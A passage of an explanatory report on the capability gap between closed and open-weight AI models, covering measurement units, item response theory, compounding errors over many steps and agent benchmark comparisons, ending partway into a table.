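# Single-turn benchmarks and the capability gap between closed and open AI models

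## What is being compared, and how is a gap measured?

A large language model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a prompt. Some developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, while others publish the weights for anyone to use. The published models have trailed the private ones for years, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on the test. The two groups often score within a few points of each other on exams made up of separate questions, but the published models often fall further behind on tests that require many steps of work with tools. It is unclear whether the many steps cause the wider gap or whether it appears because these tests are newer, harder and less public.

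### Closed, open-weight and local models

A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer, so others can use it only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the same distinction, for instance in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

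The size of the gap matters for safety because a developer that holds the only copy of a model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, points out in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The lag between closed and open models is therefore roughly the time available to prepare before a capability that first appeared under a developer's control becomes available to anyone. Some safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) rely on this lag.

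*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks closed and open-weight models on the Progress Index, which combines many tests into one score and is produced by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, and Amazon Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323.

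A local model is an open-weight model that someone runs on hardware they control. How far it trails the leading models depends on that hardware, because the best open-weight models are enormous. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes each and still need about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits each, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A good gaming graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes. A company with a suitable cluster can run the leading open-weight model, but the owner of one card can run only a far smaller one. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best model that one server can run ten index points below the top, and the best that a single graphics processor can run twenty-three points below. A claim about the "open" gap therefore does not apply to the "local" gap, or vice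 versa.

### A question, a conversation and a job

A single-turn benchmark gives the model one prompt and grades one answer. OTIS-AIME 2025, for example, has thirty competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A much easier problem in the same format is to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The model may reason at length before it replies, but it replies only once, and the grader checks whether its answer is 400.

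A multi-turn task runs over several exchanges, and the later messages depend on the earlier ones. For example, a user might ask for a week of dinners for four, then mention that one guest cannot eat nuts, then ask for a shopping list. A list that includes almonds is a failure, even if it would have been a good answer to the third message alone.

An agent benchmark puts the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model issues a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a real software project and a bug report. If the report describes a calendar that crashes on leap days, the model might search the code, reproduce the crash, edit a file, run the program, find that the edit broke something else and try again. The score comes from running tests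 on the changed code, and anything the model writes about its work doesn't count.

Agent tasks often start from a single human message, so most of the back-and-forth is between the model and its tools. They don't have to be long. Later in this report, a "long-horizon task" means a connected piece of work that takes a skilled person hours or more and can't be split into independent parts.

### Four units for one gap

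The obvious way to measure a gap is in score points. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a single-turn set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, a gap of 4.1 points. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 hard hacking puzzles that models work on with tools, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%, a gap of 31.2 points.

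The two gaps are closer in size when measured in odds, the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. On the science questions, GPT-5.5's score of 95.5% is odds of about 21 to 1 and GLM-5.2's 91.4% is about 10.6 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds were twice as high. On the hacking puzzles they were 3.7 times as high. In points, the hacking gap is nearly eight times the science gap, but much of that factor comes from the scale, since two models that both score above 90% can't differ by as much as 10 points.

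The gap can be measured as a lag in months. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the open-weight model was about six months behind when it came out. Policymakers can use this unit directly, but a six-month lag when the frontier is moving slowly may be a smaller capability gap than a three-month lag when it is moving fast.

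The last unit is a ratio of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model should complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes such estimates, and Mozilla fitted simplified trends to them. In that fit, open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months. The two figures together give the ratio:

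closed horizon ÷ open horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can complete a twelve-hour task half the time, the best open-weight model should be able to complete a task of about seven hours at the same rate.

### Looking back and looking forward

"Four months behind" can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the closed frontier was at the level of today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, because the data for them already exist, and "lag" on its own means the backward-looking lag.

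The backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag by Raschka's count was 64 days, the time since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December it was 93 days, although neither model had changed. Open-weight models therefore look better in reports that give the lag at release than in reports that average it over every day.

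The forward-looking lag equals the backward one only if both groups improve at the same rate. In Mozilla's fit, the open-weight horizon doubles every 3.9 months and the closed one every 5.5. If both trends held, open-weight models would reach the present closed horizon in about 3.1 months, although they now match the closed horizon of 4.4 months ago. But trends of this sort often fail to hold. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on that date. Dborin meant the prediction partly as a joke, and repeating the exercise on eighteen separate benchmarks gave an average lag that stayed almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days, as measured by Raschka on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

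### Item response theory

Measuring all these lags requires a common scale for models that took different tests. Both CAISI and the research group Epoch AI get one from item response theory, a method from educational testing. When students sit different exams, a student who scores 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who scores 80% on an easy exam, and nobody knows in advance which exams are hard. If enough students share enough questions, a statistician can estimate the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together by finding the values that best explain who got what right. For AI, the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

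CAISI uses the simplest version, with one parameter for each task. The probability that a model succeeds is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. With ability one unit above difficulty the probability is 73%, with two units it is 88%, and then the curve flattens towards 100%. Rearranging the formula gives

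p ÷ (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

so on any given task the odds of two models differ by a factor of e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The difficulty cancels out. A gap in ability on this scale is an odds ratio under another name.

On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, and 200 points to about a threefold difference. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a 460-point difference that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 61% chance; if V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. Ratios like this are usually larger than ones computed from a benchmark's total score, because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve with tasks that neither does, which dilutes the difference.

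Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds one more parameter. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with scores on whole benchmarks, and each benchmark gets a slope α as well as a difficulty:

expected score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

A steep slope means scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of capability. Epoch's example compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult (145.4 on the index) but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For two models at 142 and 150 on the index, the formula predicts scores of about 43% and 59% on WeirdML, but 33% and 72% on ARC-AGI. The same eight-point gap in capability produces a gap of 16 score points on WeirdML and 39 on ARC-AGI, which is a good reason not to compare raw point gaps across benchmarks.

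The index has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When the index launched, Epoch observed that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, an eight-point gap would be a threefold difference in task length, well above the 1.74-fold difference in Mozilla's fit, so conversions between these units are rough.

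Both scales also give each model a single overall ability, which assumes that the gap between two models is the same for every kind of work. That assumption matters for the question of long tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, concede that it is over-simplified. An overall index can show how far behind open-weight models are on a particular mix of tests, but finding out whether agent work accounts for the gap requires comparing the models on each type of test separately.

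The choice of benchmark mix can change the measured gap by months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as closed models that were then two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro on its own suite, which it had committed to in advance and which included non-public tests, and found it similar to GPT-5, then about eight months old.

### The headline figures

Epoch AI publishes the most widely cited estimates of the lag. In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. Its May 2026 update put the average for 1 January to 28 May of that year at four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

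For each day in the period covered by the update, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest index value so far and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. This standard is lenient, because Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows how much the two rules can differ. Its estimate of 151.6 lies between those of GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), but its uncertainty interval of 148.4 to 159.3 includes the estimate of 158.2 for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month.

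Epoch AI had not replaced the four-month average by late October 2026. *Open-weight models*, its dated list of work on the subject, has only narrower results after May, including a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Two later snapshots suggest that the overall gap had not widened. Mozilla found a five-point difference on the ECI on 1 September, and Raschka found a lag of 93 days, or about three months, in December. Neither is directly comparable with the four-month average, because each describes a single day and Raschka used a different index.

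These counts all leave out closed models that the public cannot use. Epoch AI notes that leading developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and a model without enough public scores gets no index value. Epoch also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Leaving out unreleased models and private benchmarks makes the gap look smaller, so the estimate of three or four months is more likely to be too low than too high.

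## Why can near-equal scores on single questions hide a large gap over many steps?

When two models both score high, a small gap in points can be a large relative difference in errors. On CAISI's science questions, GLM-5.2 gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5, or about four extra mistakes per hundred separate questions. In a long task, one mistake can spoil every later step that depends on it, so the same difference in error rate may determine whether a model finishes the work.

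If errors compound in this way, the gap should grow with the length of the task. But easy tests of any length also reduce the difference in scores between unequal models. Models also do worse when the information they need is spread over several messages, but this would widen the gap only if it hurt the performance of open-weight models more.

### Errors that compound

Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that success at one step has no bearing on the next, and that any error ruins the task. The model then completes the task with probability

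P(success) = pⁿ

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

n₅₀ = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. For a model that gets 99.9% right, that length rises to about 693 steps. Yet their scores on single questions would differ by only 0.9 percentage points. On a 200-question test, the first model would make two errors on average and the second 0.2, a difference that chance could easily hide.

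| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 93.3% | 43.3 |
| 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 69.8 |
| 693 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 49.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 13.5% | 13.5 |

The gap in points peaks at around 250 steps and then shrinks, because both models eventually fail. An agent benchmark therefore shows the widest gap when its tasks are long enough that one model fails but the other doesn't.

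When errors are rare, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the ratio of two models' 50% lengths is roughly the inverse of the ratio of their error rates. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts errors tenfold and makes the 50% length ten times as long. The same 0.9-point gain from 90% to 90.9% increases the 50% length by only about a tenth, from 6.6 steps to 7.3.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show that progress can seem to slow on short tests while the length of task that models can finish may still grow exponentially. This can happen when per-step accuracy approaches 100% in ever smaller gains. The same arithmetic applies to two models compared at the same time.

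Putting benchmark scores straight into the formula would be a mistake, though, because most steps in a programming job are much easier than hard science questions, and some are of a quite different kind. The scores of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the science questions give 50% lengths of about 8 and 15, which are the numbers of such questions each model has a 50% chance of answering correctly in a row.

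### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come with a count of their steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time a human expert would need. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Each agent would then have a half-life, and one with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

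The half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, so it predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which Ord judged close enough given the noise in the data. Across METR's 170 tasks, Ord's curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter.

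On this model, if the best closed AI has a time horizon of twelve hours and the best open-weight AI has one of seven, as in the example based on Mozilla's trends, their success rates are 94% and 91% on one-hour tasks, and 50% and 30% on twelve-hour tasks. The gap grows from about 4 points to 20, which is close to the largest gap possible at that ratio of horizons. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by 31 points. If compounding alone explained that lead, GPT-5.5's horizon on such puzzles would have to be more than 2.5 times as long as GLM-5.2's.

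### Scores near the ceiling

A short test can also hide a large difference in ability simply because its questions are easy, regardless of how many steps they take. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is a fourteenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. That lead raises a 10% chance of success to 61% and a 50% chance to 93%, but it raises a 97% chance to only 99.8% because there is almost no room left to improve. The same lead therefore appears as a gap of 51 points, 43 points or less than 3, depending on the difficulty of the task.

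In CAISI's tests, both models scored near the maximum on three sets of competition mathematics, which left little room for a gap. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. The gaps were far wider on the hacking puzzles, where V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 71%, and on PortBench (44% against 78%), a private test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

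Working in many steps may not explain this pattern, even though the mathematics is single-turn and the other two are agent benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that each take one answer, produced scores of 46% and 79%. That 33-point gap is almost the same as PortBench's 34, and the two tests were about equally difficult for V4 Pro. The questions in both tests were also non-public, which may have contributed to both gaps.

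But ceilings can't explain every small gap. V4 Pro scored 74% on both SWE-bench Verified, an agent benchmark, and FrontierScience, a set of olympiad and research-level science problems. If every task were of average difficulty, a fourteenfold rise in the odds of success would take 74% to about 98%, but GPT-5.5 scored only 81% and 79%. The mix of easy and hard tasks in each benchmark explains part of the shortfall, but GPT-5.5's actual lead may also have been smaller on these kinds of work.

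### Tasks that arrive in pieces

People often leave things out of a first message and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects models' performance by splitting 600 single-turn instructions into pieces. One instruction is to work out how long a boy will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, another model plays the user. Its first message contains only the question of how long it will be before the boy is ready, and later messages add the remaining facts, at most one per message. The right answer is five hours, but a model that answers before the melting is mentioned will probably give three.

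The instructions covered programming, database queries, calls to other software, arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. Laban and colleagues ran fifteen models ten times on each instruction in each format, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when models received the instruction piece by piece than when they received it in full. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list, kept 95% of their full-instruction score, so the rewording does not account for the drop.

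Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on the wrong answer. Minimizing the randomness of their output didn't solve the problem. Repeating all the user's facts in one last message raised the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 59% to 77% on four of the tasks, which was still below the 93% it had scored with the full instruction.

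Open-weight and closed models lost almost the same share of their single-turn scores. On average, the seven open-weight models kept 60.9% and the eight closed models kept 61.1%. The models that kept the most (Llama 4 Scout, at 66.1%) and the least were both open-weight. An equal proportional loss shrinks the gap in points. Two models at 90% and 80% would fall to about 55% and 49%, narrowing the gap from ten points to six.

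These models are now old, and the results of a newer comparison are less even. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models in September 2026. The closed models lost 13.7 points (GPT-5.6 Luna), 16.4 points (Grok 4.5) and 19.3 points (GPT-4o), while the two open-weight models lost 21.1 points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22.4 points (Qwen3-14B). But five models are too few to separate the effect of openness from the effects of size and age. Qwen3-14B is small enough to run on a home computer, DeepSeek V3.2 is older than the two best closed models tested, and GPT-4o did only slightly better than DeepSeek. The experiment also limited replies to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room for the long reasoning that current models normally do.

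In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how well personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, open-weight models also deteriorated more than closed ones as the state of the conversation changed. The smallest loss was 43%, for Qwen3-VL-30B. The loss was 98% for Qwen3-VL-4B and even higher for another model, whereas GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly in all three states tested. GPT-5 sometimes used tools to look up old material, while the open-weight models mostly relied on what was already in their context. All the open-weight models were small, with roughly 4 to 30 billion weights, so the result is better evidence about local models than about the best open-weight ones.

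A better model can also lose more points as a conversation continues. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5 led GPT-4o by 17 points on the first question and by 8.8 points two questions later. Both models are closed, so this is not evidence about openness, but it counts against the idea that conversation always widens the gap between a strong model and a weak one. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) similarly found that, for systems that look up documents before answering, performance on complete questions did not predict performance on questions given in pieces.

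Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models in these experiments can still do the tasks, but fail because they misread what the user wants. They report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding greatly reduces the loss in performance. If they are right, the effect should matter little on most agent benchmarks, where the first message usually contains the whole task. Piecemeal instructions may widen the gap for small local models, but present evidence gives no good reason to think they do so for the largest open-weight ones.

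### Long runs of easy steps

Even an agent with complete instructions has to work from a growing record of its own actions, and some of those will be wrong. Sinha and colleagues built a task to isolate this problem. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it receives one word and must look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

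Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the experiment, had less than a 50% chance of a perfect record. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy per step must therefore have dropped as the task went on, and the formula pⁿ, with p taken from the first step, greatly overestimated the chance of a perfect record.

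To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of those answers were correct, the largest open-weight models of the time were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in both large and small models. Earlier errors made later ones more likely when the models had to answer immediately. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were no less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

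Reasoning also helped when the model had to do all the additions in one reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six steps. With it, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, measured as the longest sum it got right at least 80% of the time. Among closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The widest gap was therefore between GPT-5 and all the other models, while R1 was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading closed model. These figures are from 2025 and don't show how present models compare.

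Li and colleagues looked for the same kind of harm in newer models by replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In the tasks marked simply right or wrong, this turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, a small part of what the models had lost by getting the task in pieces. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its earlier replies, so a model's earlier replies can evidently help it as well as mislead it.

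Errors can also persist in the work itself. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with DELEGATE-52, a set of editing jobs from 52 professions. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. Each edit starts in a fresh session, so only the document carries errors forward. The model makes ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and is scored on how closely the final document matches the original.

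If each round trip preserved the same share of what was left, the score after ten trips would equal the one-trip score raised to the tenth power. These scores measure similarity, not the chance of success, so this is only a rough test of compounding.

| Model | Weights | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Prediction for 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
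| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | 82.4 | 35.5 | 14 |

The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 5.7 points to 16.8. Compounding seems to widen a small early difference, but the final gap was only about half the 33 points the formula predicts. Closed models also didn't always hold up better over many steps. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, started level with GPT-5 and finished nearly 16 points ahead.

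Rare round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and many others did almost no harm. In this respect the results resemble the pⁿ model, in which one bad step is enough to ruin the task. But fewer runs had these large drops than a constant rate would predict. Kimi K2.5 had one in 18.5% of runs during the first round trip. If drops had continued independently at that rate, 87% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 61% did. Some documents may have been harder than others, so that the same ones kept going wrong.

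### What changes if steps are not independent?

Agents can notice mistakes and repair them. When a program crashes, for example, the agent can edit the code and run it again. If both models in the worked example repair half their errors, their per-step accuracy rises from 99% and 99.9% to 99.5% and 99.95%. Their 50% lengths double, to about 138 and 1,386 steps, but the tenfold ratio between them doesn't change.

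The gap changes if one model is better than the other at repairing errors. Suppose two models both get 99% of steps right at first, but one fixes half of its errors and the other fixes nine in ten. They would have a 50% chance of completing tasks of 138 and 693 steps, respectively. A test of single steps that gives no chance to recover would show no gap. If closed models are better at repair, the hidden gap could therefore be larger than the basic model predicts. Ord raised the possibility that humans are better at repair than AI, because people's success rates in METR's data fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

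The failure rate could also fall during a task, for instance because the early steps settle whether the agent has understood the problem. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in favour of this view. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with one more parameter:

P(success) = exp(−(t ÷ s)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and declines as the task goes on when k is below 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was 0.37.

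The effect of a declining failure rate on the gap depends on whether one holds fixed the models' horizons or their error rates on short tasks. With horizons of twelve and seven hours again, and k = 0.6 for both models, the success rates on twelve-hour tasks are 50% and 38%, a gap of 12 points instead of the 20 under a constant rate. On one-hour tasks they are 86% and 81%, both lower than under a constant rate. If one instead starts from failure rates of 1% and 0.1% on a single step, the 50% lengths are about 1,160 and 54,000 steps, which are 47 times apart, compared with ten times under a constant rate. The gap in success rates then appears at longer lengths and extends over a far wider range of them.

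Such a curve doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Imagine that an agent fails 10% of the steps in one group of tasks and 0.1% in another. After 50 steps, nearly all the attempts still going belong to the easier group, so the average failure rate has fallen sharply even though neither group's rate has changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kinds fitted to METR's data can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

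Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. If the failure rate on a task is constant, the chance that two separate runs both succeed equals the chance of completing one task twice as long. This also holds on average across tasks of unequal difficulty, if the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. Zhao could therefore compare the curve for two successes with the curve for one. A shift of more than one doubling in task length would suggest that the failure rate falls during a task, while a smaller shift would suggest that it rises.

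No model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range for a falling failure rate in any of the main analyses. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the intervals from separately launched runs all lay in the range for a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and no leading model showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that a longer task behaves like a shorter one continued, which these data can't confirm. The evidence therefore neither supports nor refutes Ord's revised view. If the failure rate does rise within a task, as it did in the running-total experiment, a gap between models appears in fewer steps than pⁿ predicts. With k = 2 and the same first-step failure rates of 1% and 0.1%, success falls to 50% at only about 8 and 26 steps.

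The repeated runs also suggest that chance plays a smaller part than in the basic model. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. An agent often seems either able or unable to do a task, perhaps because one step is beyond it.

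If hard steps are scattered through all tasks, longer tasks are more likely to contain one. Suppose one model can't do 1% of steps and another can't do 0.1%. Average success then falls with length exactly as in the worked example, with the same gap, even though each model either always completes a given task or always fails it. But if every task has just one hard step, whatever its length, the gap doesn't grow with length. If one model can do the hard step in 60% of tasks and the other in 80%, and neither has trouble with the rest, the gap is 20 points whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. A single question that isolated the hard step would show the same gap.

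## How large is the gap on agent benchmarks?

When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it ran the same models on single-turn and agent tests, so the gaps can be compared fairly directly. GLM-5.2 finished within 5 points of GPT-5.5 on every single-turn test but trailed it by 6 to 36 points on the agent tests.

### The same models on both kinds of test

The table below compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release. Scores are percentages. The last column is GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by GLM-5.2's.

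| Test | Type | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | single-turn | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 2.0 |
| FrontierScience (science) | single-turn | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 1.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | single-turn | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 | undefined |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | single-turn | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 1.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | single-turn | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 | 1.7 |
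| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | agent | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | agent | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | agent | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 3.7 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | agent | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 5.0 |

CAISI used the same basic scaffold for all the models and the same limits within each test. It also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards so that blocked requests would not lower their scores. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its own copy of GLM-5.2 worked properly.

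The odds ratios on the easiest tests are very uncertain. Taking CAISI's standard errors at face value, the 95% range for the ratio on GPQA Diamond is about 0.9 to 4.7, which includes the 3.7 from the hacking puzzles. GPQA Diamond alone therefore isn't enough to establish that the gap is smaller on single questions. FrontierScience is better evidence because both models had room to improve. Its range is 0.8 to 2.1, entirely below the range of 2.6 to 5.2 for the hacking puzzles. At least on these two tests, the larger gap on agent work is not just an effect of the scale used to measure it.

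The gap on SWE-bench Verified is small or moderate, depending on which closed model represents the frontier. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by only 5.7 points, which makes this benchmark look like an exception, but GPT-5.5 was unusually weak for a closed model on this test. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, led by 11.8 points, and Mythos Preview led by 14.3, with odds of solving a task 2.8 times as high.

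Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower than GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and two of the three mathematics tests, and 5 points higher on FrontierScience. A user comparing these single-turn scores would have had little reason to expect Opus 4.8 to lead on all four agent tests, as it did, by 9 to 19 points. Its odds of success on those tests were 1.4 to 2.3 times GLM-5.2's, a smaller and more even lead than GPT-5.5's.

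The ratio for PortBench is only illustrative, because CAISI scored the test by the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten programs passed, not by the share of programs that worked completely. Suppose one model rewrites seven of ten tools perfectly and fails every test case for the other three, while another gets every tool 70% right. Both score 70%, but the second has not finished a single tool. SWE-bench Verified, as CAISI describes its scoring, also gives partial credit. So does ExploitBench, where a model earns credit for each of up to 16 stages on the way to a full attack on a browser component. Of the four agent tests, only the hacking puzzles are scored by whole tasks solved.

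The closed models also scored differently from one another on those puzzles. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 22 points, more than twice Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2. Some of the 31-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 may therefore reflect GPT-5.5's particular strength at hacking puzzles. A later section discusses what the cyber scores mean for real attacks.

### Gaps in different kinds of agent work

An older comparison, *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, January 2026), covers more models and a wider range of work. It tested five closed and four open-weight models on 138 tasks, grouped into 32 scenarios. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens on average. In one, the agent builds a browser version of Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, and then adds features over five tasks. Scripts click through the finished game and record it, and other AI models grade the code and the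 recordings against a list of requirements.

The closed models averaged 48.4% and the open-weight ones 32.1%. GPT-5.2 led the closed group with 56.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. GLM-4.6 led the open-weight group with 38.6%, ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The closed models' odds of success were about twice as high, whether one compares the group averages or the two leaders.

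Averaging the published scores within each type of work gives a much less uniform picture:

| Type of work | Closed average | Open-weight average | Gap in points |
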